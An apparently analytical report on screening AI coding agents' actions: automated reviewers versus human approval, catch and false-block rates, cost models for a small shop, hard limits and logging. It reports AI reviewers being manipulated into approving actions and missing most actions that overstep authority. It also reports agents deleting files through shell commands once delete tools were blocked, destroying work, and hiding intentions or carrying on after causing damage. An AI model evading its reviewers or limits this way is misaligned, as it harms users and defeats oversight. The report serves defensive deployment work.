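The miss rates don't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better, because real cases may be harder than artificial ones. The blocking rates aren't comparable either, because OpenAI's 0.9% is a share of only the requests to leave the sandbox. As a share of all actions, it is about 0.07%. OpenAI also compared its reviewer with users' own approvals, and users approve almost everything, so some of those blocks may have been correct.

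Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about what a reviewer should read. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from its classifier so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision, and withholds tool output because it may contain an attacker's instructions. It found that including both made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. But without tool output, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the number of the job it is about to cancel or made it up. OpenAI's reviewer can check such facts, but what it reads may mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues found in tests that attackers could sometimes get the reviewer to approve an action it should have refused. They also warn that the reviewer can't detect a model that deliberately hides its intentions, or see anything that happens inside the sandbox.

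### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic's main evidence from real use is a comparison of flagged sessions. Serious harm occurred in 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The sessions came from May and June 2026, and only from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how much harm it contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. "Serious" meant at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting records from a live database. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

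Both percentages cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions were flagged or how many there were in total. The rate of serious harm across all sessions could therefore be the same in both modes. Suppose there were 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 auto mode sessions, with serious harm in 63 of each. If the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, harm would appear in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. Auto mode sessions could be flagged more often if, for example, an action blocked by the classifier were enough to get a session flagged.

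Users also chose their own mode. The engineer at Gusto who checks every step by hand when the agent has access to live systems would put his riskiest work in the manual group, where serious harm is more likely whatever the method of approval. Other differences could make manual approval look safer. For example, auto mode sessions probably run longer, which gives more opportunities for something to go wrong. The comparison makes it less likely that auto mode is much more dangerous than manual approval as people practise it, but it doesn't establish that switching to auto mode would cut serious harm by more than half.

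### Whether products already screen by risk

Wang, Li and Tian write that no product used risk-adaptive screening, which lets low-risk actions through and asks a person only about the others. They call it the only principled solution to the conflict between fatigue and security, and cite a research system, RTBAS, that prevented every targeted attack in its tests with a 2% loss of usefulness.

The survey's appendix doesn't fully support the claim. It lists Cursor among the systems that ask for approval only when the estimated risk is high, and describes Codex as close to this because it asks only when an action would leave the sandbox. Anthropic also released a preview of auto mode on March 24, 2026, before the survey's April cut-off, and OpenAI released Auto-review in late April.

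The claim is now out of date. Anthropic made auto mode available to all Claude Code users on July 10 and made it the default on individual and Team plans in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new terminal and VS Code sessions have started in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, unless another mode is set.

Wang, Li and Tian wanted a person to decide about high-risk actions. But Auto mode and Auto-review usually refuse such actions and let the agent look for another way, involving a person only if that fails. This takes less of people's time, but when the reviewer wrongly approves an action, nobody gets a chance to stop it.

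### Actions that should still go to a person

Both companies leave some decisions to people. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Auto mode is meant never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. In Codex, a user can overrule a refusal, but OpenAI limits the approval to one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can refuse it again.

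A deployer can also require a person to approve every irreversible action, even one the second model would allow. If the agent takes about one irreversible action every three sessions, as roughly estimated earlier, approval requests would be rare enough that each could show exactly what the agent will do and why nobody can undo it.

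## Working out the costs for one deployment

A precaution is worth using when the harm it prevents is worth more than the time and money it takes. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if it goes ahead, and k the catch rate. Without a check, the average loss is p × L. With one, harmful actions still get through a share (1 − k) of the time, so the average loss is p × (1 − k) × L. The check therefore saves p × k × L, and it pays when

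p × k × L > machine cost + delay cost + human time

with everything in dollars per action. False blocks add a further cost to the right-hand side, equal to their frequency times the average cost of one.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, used expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes, to decide when software should ask its user a question. His program, LookOut, read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then opened the calendar, asked the user, or did nothing, whichever had the highest expected utility. Doing nothing is best below one cut-off probability, opening the calendar is best above a second, higher one, and asking is best between them.

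The same comparison works for an agent. Suppose an agent could send a customer an offer worth $10 to the company, but sending it by mistake would cost $200. Asking a manager takes $1 of her time. If q is the chance that the offer is a mistake, the average costs are:

| Choice | Manager catches every mistake | Manager catches 13.6% of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Send it | q × $200 | q × $200 |
| Ask | $1 | $1 + q × 0.864 × $200 |
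| Drop it | (1 − q) × $10 | (1 − q) × $10 |

With a perfectly attentive manager, asking is cheapest when q is between 0.5% and 90%. If the manager catches as few mistakes as Anthropic's paid testers did, asking is cheapest only when q is between about 3.7% and 4.9%. Above that range, the agent should drop the offer, because she would probably approve the mistake.

Zhou and colleagues note that Horvitz's model covers single decisions, but an agent's mistakes can carry over into later steps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect to a simple model. If mistakes don't carry over, a deployer should review every action when the average harm exceeds the cost of a review, and none otherwise. If they do, it can be best to review only some. In one example, where the average harm is a third of the review cost, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. The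 model is conceptual, not estimated from data, and it assumes a review removes all the harm. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of the harm, the average harm must be more than seven times the review cost for reviewing to be worthwhile.

### One confirmation request

Suppose an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $20,000 loss, so the average loss is $2. A person whose time is worth $100 an hour spends ten seconds on the request, which costs $0.28. These inputs are illustrative, but the catch rates come from the experiments on attention described earlier.

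| Who checks the action | Catch rate | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $0.10 |
| Anthropic's testers, on average | 13.6% | $0.27 |
| Yan's participants | 59.6% | $1.19 |
| Automated review, on the testers' commands | 89% | $1.78 |

At 13.6%, the request costs a cent more than it saves. That difference is too small to justify dropping the request, since an answer in eight seconds would cost $0.22 and make it worthwhile. The request clearly loses money at 5% and clearly saves money at 59.6%.

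Automated review is cheap by comparison. The reviewer in *Shall We Approve?* cost 1.9 cents in model calls for a whole task and took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision. A person adds little once automated review is in place. Anthropic's testers stopped only six commands that automated review missed. At that rate, each extra check by a person would cost 28 cents of their time and prevent about one cent of harm.

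The 1 in 10,000 is the hardest input to estimate. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found 11 episodes of damage that was hard to reverse, such as an agent rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. That is about one per 1,900 sessions. The paper also cites a collection of 6,000 sessions with more than 355,000 tool calls, or 59 per session. At that rate, serious damage occurred about once in 110,000 tool calls. But if all of it came from the 0.8% of calls that Anthropic found to be irreversible, it occurred about once in 900 of those calls.

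So the same 11 episodes can support an estimate well above or well below 1 in 10,000, depending on which actions the deployer counts. The true number may also be higher, because the study includes only problems that a developer complained about in the chat. Severity was also hard to judge, and the model that graded it agreed with the experts' labels only 64% of the time.

### A week at an online shop

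To apply the rule to a whole deployment, suppose a small online shop has an agent that maintains its website, orders stock and writes to customers. In one week the agent makes 2,000 tool calls, about 46 sessions at GitHub Copilot's average. The share of read-only calls (77%) comes from the DeltaBox test and the share of irreversible calls (0.8%) comes from Anthropic's figure, but the losses are invented.

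| Class | Actions | Chance of harm | Loss | Average harm per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 1,540 | Ignored | Ignored | $0 |
| Reversible: edits to website files | 400 | 1 in 100 | $10 to repair | $40 |
| Compensable: stock orders and bookings | 44 | 1 in 100 | $50 in fees | $22 |
| Irreversible: customer emails and permanent deletions | 16 | 1 in 10,000 | $20,000 | $32 |
| Total | 2,000 | | | $94 |

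The example assumes four bad edits in 46 sessions. This has some basis in data, since Tang and colleagues found 1,361 episodes of easily reversed damage, which would be about three in 46 sessions.

One of the 44 orders is urgent. On Wednesday morning the agent finds a supplier's discount that would save the shop $150 but expires at 3 p.m.

The shop considers four policies:

- Ask about everything. The owner approves each of the 460 actions that change something. She spends ten seconds on each and catches 13.6% of the harm. There is a 10% chance that she answers the request about the discount too late.
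- Stage and review once. All changes, orders and emails wait for a six-minute review at 5 p.m. each day. The agent's own corrections and the owner's review together prevent half the harm.
- Automated review. A second model checks orders, bookings and irreversible actions, and catches 89% of the harm. Edits to the website go through unchecked, as edits inside a project do in Anthropic's auto mode. The model wrongly blocks 0.4% of the 2,000 calls, or eight a week.
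- No precaution. Every action runs at once.

The assumption that staging prevents half the harm comes from a *Shall We Approve?* test in which damage was hidden inside ordinary commands. Harm occurred in 35.3% of the dangerous tasks when the agent worked on the YoloFS staging system, and in 71.6% when an agent had no protection. The comparison is rough because the two agents ran in different programs. The example also assumes that the owner wrongly refuses 1% of changes under either of the first two policies, and that each wrong refusal costs $1.

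| Weekly cost | Ask about everything | Stage and review once | Automated review | No precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that still happens | $81 | $47 | $46 | $94 |
| Human time | $128 | $50 | $0 | $0 |
| Delay to the urgent order | $15 | $150 | $1 | $0 |
| False blocks | $5 | $5 | $8 | $0 |
| Machine cost | $0 | $1 | $1 | $0 |
| Total | $229 | $253 | $56 | $94 |

Automated review is the cheapest policy here, and asking the owner about everything costs more than twice as much as having no precaution. Asking would cost more than no precaution however carefully she checked, because her time costs $128 and she could prevent at most $94 of harm. The true cost of asking would be higher, since the table leaves out the time she needs to return to other work. Most of her time goes to file edits, which each cost 28 cents to check and cause an average of ten cents of harm.

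Staging costs the most because of a single action out of 2,000. The order waits until 5 p.m. and the discount expires at 3 p.m., so the shop is certain to lose the $150. If the agent sends any request with a deadline to the owner at once, the expected delay cost falls to $15 and the weekly total to $118. Taking no precaution would still cost less, because the daily review takes $50 of time and much of the harm it prevents is cheap to repair.

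### Inputs that change the ranking

Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were. The staging column now includes the exception for requests with deadlines.

| Assumption | Ask about everything | Stage and review once | Automated review | No precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | $229 | $118 | $56 | $94 |
| The owner catches 59.6% of harm when asked | $185 | $118 | $56 | $94 |
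| Irreversible actions go wrong 1 time in 1,000 | $477 | $262 | $87 | $382 |
| A bad edit costs $50 to repair | $367 | $198 | $216 | $254 |
| Automated review catches 19% of harm | $229 | $118 | $93 | $94 |
| A false block costs $10 | $270 | $159 | $128 | $94 |

If irreversible actions go wrong ten times as often, which is close to the higher estimate from Tang and colleagues' data, staging becomes much cheaper than no precaution, but automated review is still cheapest. If bad edits are expensive to repair, staging is cheapest, because automated review in this example doesn't check edits. With four bad edits a week, the daily review saves enough on edits alone to cover its $50 cost once a repair costs $25 or more.

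A catch rate of 19% is plausible. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's auto mode on requests that left the target or scope of the work unclear. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 legitimate ones (19.8%). These were stress tests, so auto mode should do better in a typical week. But at that catch rate, automated review saves the shop almost nothing, and with that many false blocks it would cost more than taking no precaution.

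The catch rate also depends on what the reviewer can see. *Shall We Approve?* tested harmless-looking commands that run code with hidden damage. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. The paper's system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy and shows the reviewer what changed. With Caper, 7.8% ended in harm, and it blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the code was harmless. But Caper covers only shell commands, and the isolated copy has no internet access, so it can't try out an email or an order this way.

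The cost of a false block matters because there are eight of them a week. If each false block costs about $5.80 or more, automated review is no longer cheaper than no precaution. A false block is unlikely to cost that much if the agent finds another method, but it easily could if the agent stops and nobody notices until the next morning.

A deployer doesn't need precise figures for every input. In this example the ranking hardly depends on the machine cost, so a day would be better spent estimating the cost of repairs and false blocks than measuring the machine cost more carefully.

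### Rare, very large losses

The $32 a week for irreversible harm is an average of rare, large losses. Sixteen irreversible actions a week add up to 832 a year. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, there is an 8% chance of at least one accident in a year. The shop loses nothing in most years, but an accident would cost it $20,000.

This makes the average hard to check from experience. After a year without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 280 at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, irreversible harm would average about $1,150 a week. The shop would need about 36 years without an accident to show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000.

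The size of the loss is just as uncertain. Suppose 99 accidents in 100 cost $20,000 each, but the other one exposes every customer's data and costs $5 million. The average loss is then about $70,000, three and a half times the usual loss, because of an event the shop has probably never seen. Even a sample of 50 such accidents would have about a 60% chance of containing no $5 million case. Reports of agents misusing files show a wide range of outcomes. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether people recovered, 31% of cases were easy to put right, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved permanent loss. People are more likely to publish dramatic losses, so the share of permanent losses among all accidents is probably lower.

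Averaging also makes a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $20,000 count the same as a 1 in 10 chance of losing $20. A large company might reasonably weigh them equally, but a small shop that would go bankrupt after a $20,000 loss should not.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) deals with this by requiring an action to pass two tests. The average loss must be low, and the probability of a loss above a set size must be below a limit. Suppose the shop allows an average loss of up to $5 per action and at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing over $100. Both gambles above have an average loss of $2, so both pass the first test, but only the small one passes the second.

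### Hard limits

The two-part test still needs an estimate of a very small probability, which the shop doesn't have. A hard limit needs no such estimate because it forbids certain actions outright. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying these prohibitions first, then applying rules that automatically allow low-risk actions, and sending everything else to a person. With that order, a broad permission granted in a hurry can't override a prohibition.

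A limit also takes the decision away from the reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company's automated reviewer can approve even a high-risk action if it finds that the user has given enough authorization. That is convenient, but Anthropic's classifier made most of its known mistakes when judging whether the user had authorized an action. Anthropic lets an organisation add prohibitions that hold even when its own users ask for the action.

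Suppose one of the shop's 16 irreversible actions each week is a permanent deletion from the customer database. Under a hard limit, an employee does it by hand in five minutes, which costs $8.33. If the employee makes no mistakes, the limit prevents $2 of harm on average, so it costs about $6 a week more than it saves. The limit would save money on average if the loss would be more than about $83,000, which is plausible for a shop that could lose its whole customer database. If the loss would be smaller, the extra cost is like an insurance premium, and whether it is worth paying depends on how well the shop could survive the loss.

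Limits make most sense where the possible loss has no obvious maximum and the agent rarely needs the action. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists 199 incidents involving agents, some of which suggest where limits could help. In 27 of them, an agent took a high-impact action for which a human procedure would have required a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope. In another 25, it acted on the wrong environment, file location, recipient or amount. Of the 72 incidents in real use, 62 involved no attacker, so limits are useful even to a deployer with no reason to expect an attack. A cap on payments, for example, would stop an agent that enters an amount in the wrong unit but still allow ordinary purchases.

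A prohibition has to cover the effect, not just one command that causes it. Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports in which restrictions on an agent's ordinary tools failed to cover its shell commands. For instance, when a product blocked its built-in delete tool, the agent could still delete the file with a shell command. The shop would do better to give the agent a database account without delete permission. Limits on secrets have to cover reading them as well as sending them.

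### What to log

The inputs will change as people get used to the agent and as the vendor updates it. The shop can follow most of them with a few records:

| Record | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Seconds per approval | Long requests get answers as fast as short ones |
| Catch rate on harmless test prompts | It falls below the break-even rate |
| Share of sessions in bypass mode | It rises, especially in sessions that can reach live data |
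| Expired tasks | Requests pass their deadline without an answer |
| Rollbacks | Nobody uses them, but people still repair the agent's work by hand |

Approval times are easier to interpret when the log also records the length of each request. Horvitz found that LookOut's users spent longer on longer emails before they wanted help with scheduling, though the time levelled off for very long ones. If the owner approves a ten-word request and a hundred-word request in two seconds each, she is probably not reading the longer one.

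The break-even rule gives the lowest catch rate at which a request is worth sending. For a ten-second request about an action with an average loss of $2, this is 0.28/2, or about 14%. If the owner's catch rate on test prompts is lower than that, sending her more requests won't help, and the shop should make them rarer and clearer or use a different check. Her catch rate shouldn't matter for an action with a hard limit, because the agent can't take that action even with her approval.

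The bypass figure is most useful as a share of risk, for the reasons given with the adoption model. If it rises soon after a change in the settings, the change may have made the precaution too annoying. OpenAI similarly expected people to bypass an automated code reviewer that was slow or noisy, so it set its own to miss a few more problems in return for fewer false alarms. The log should therefore also include false blocks, which the shop can estimate by having someone check a sample of refusals each week.

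An expired task can look like an ordinary failure or leave no trace, so the shop has to record when the opportunity lapsed as well as the times of the request and the answer. Unattended runs need separate attention because Anthropic's auto mode ends them after repeated blocks, and a job due overnight may be unfinished in the morning. Adding up the value of what expired gives the shop a measured delay cost to replace the invented $15.

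Unused rollbacks are the hardest record to interpret, because the agent may have made no mistakes or nobody may have noticed them. In the hidden-damage test in *Shall We Approve?*, the agent never rolled back in 36 of the 102 dangerous runs with YoloFS, and 33 of those runs ended in harm. In the public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known. Most users noticed the damage immediately, but about one in ten found it only later. The shop can tell the two explanations apart by planting a harmless fault in a staged copy, such as a missing test file, and seeing whether the agent or the owner fixes it.
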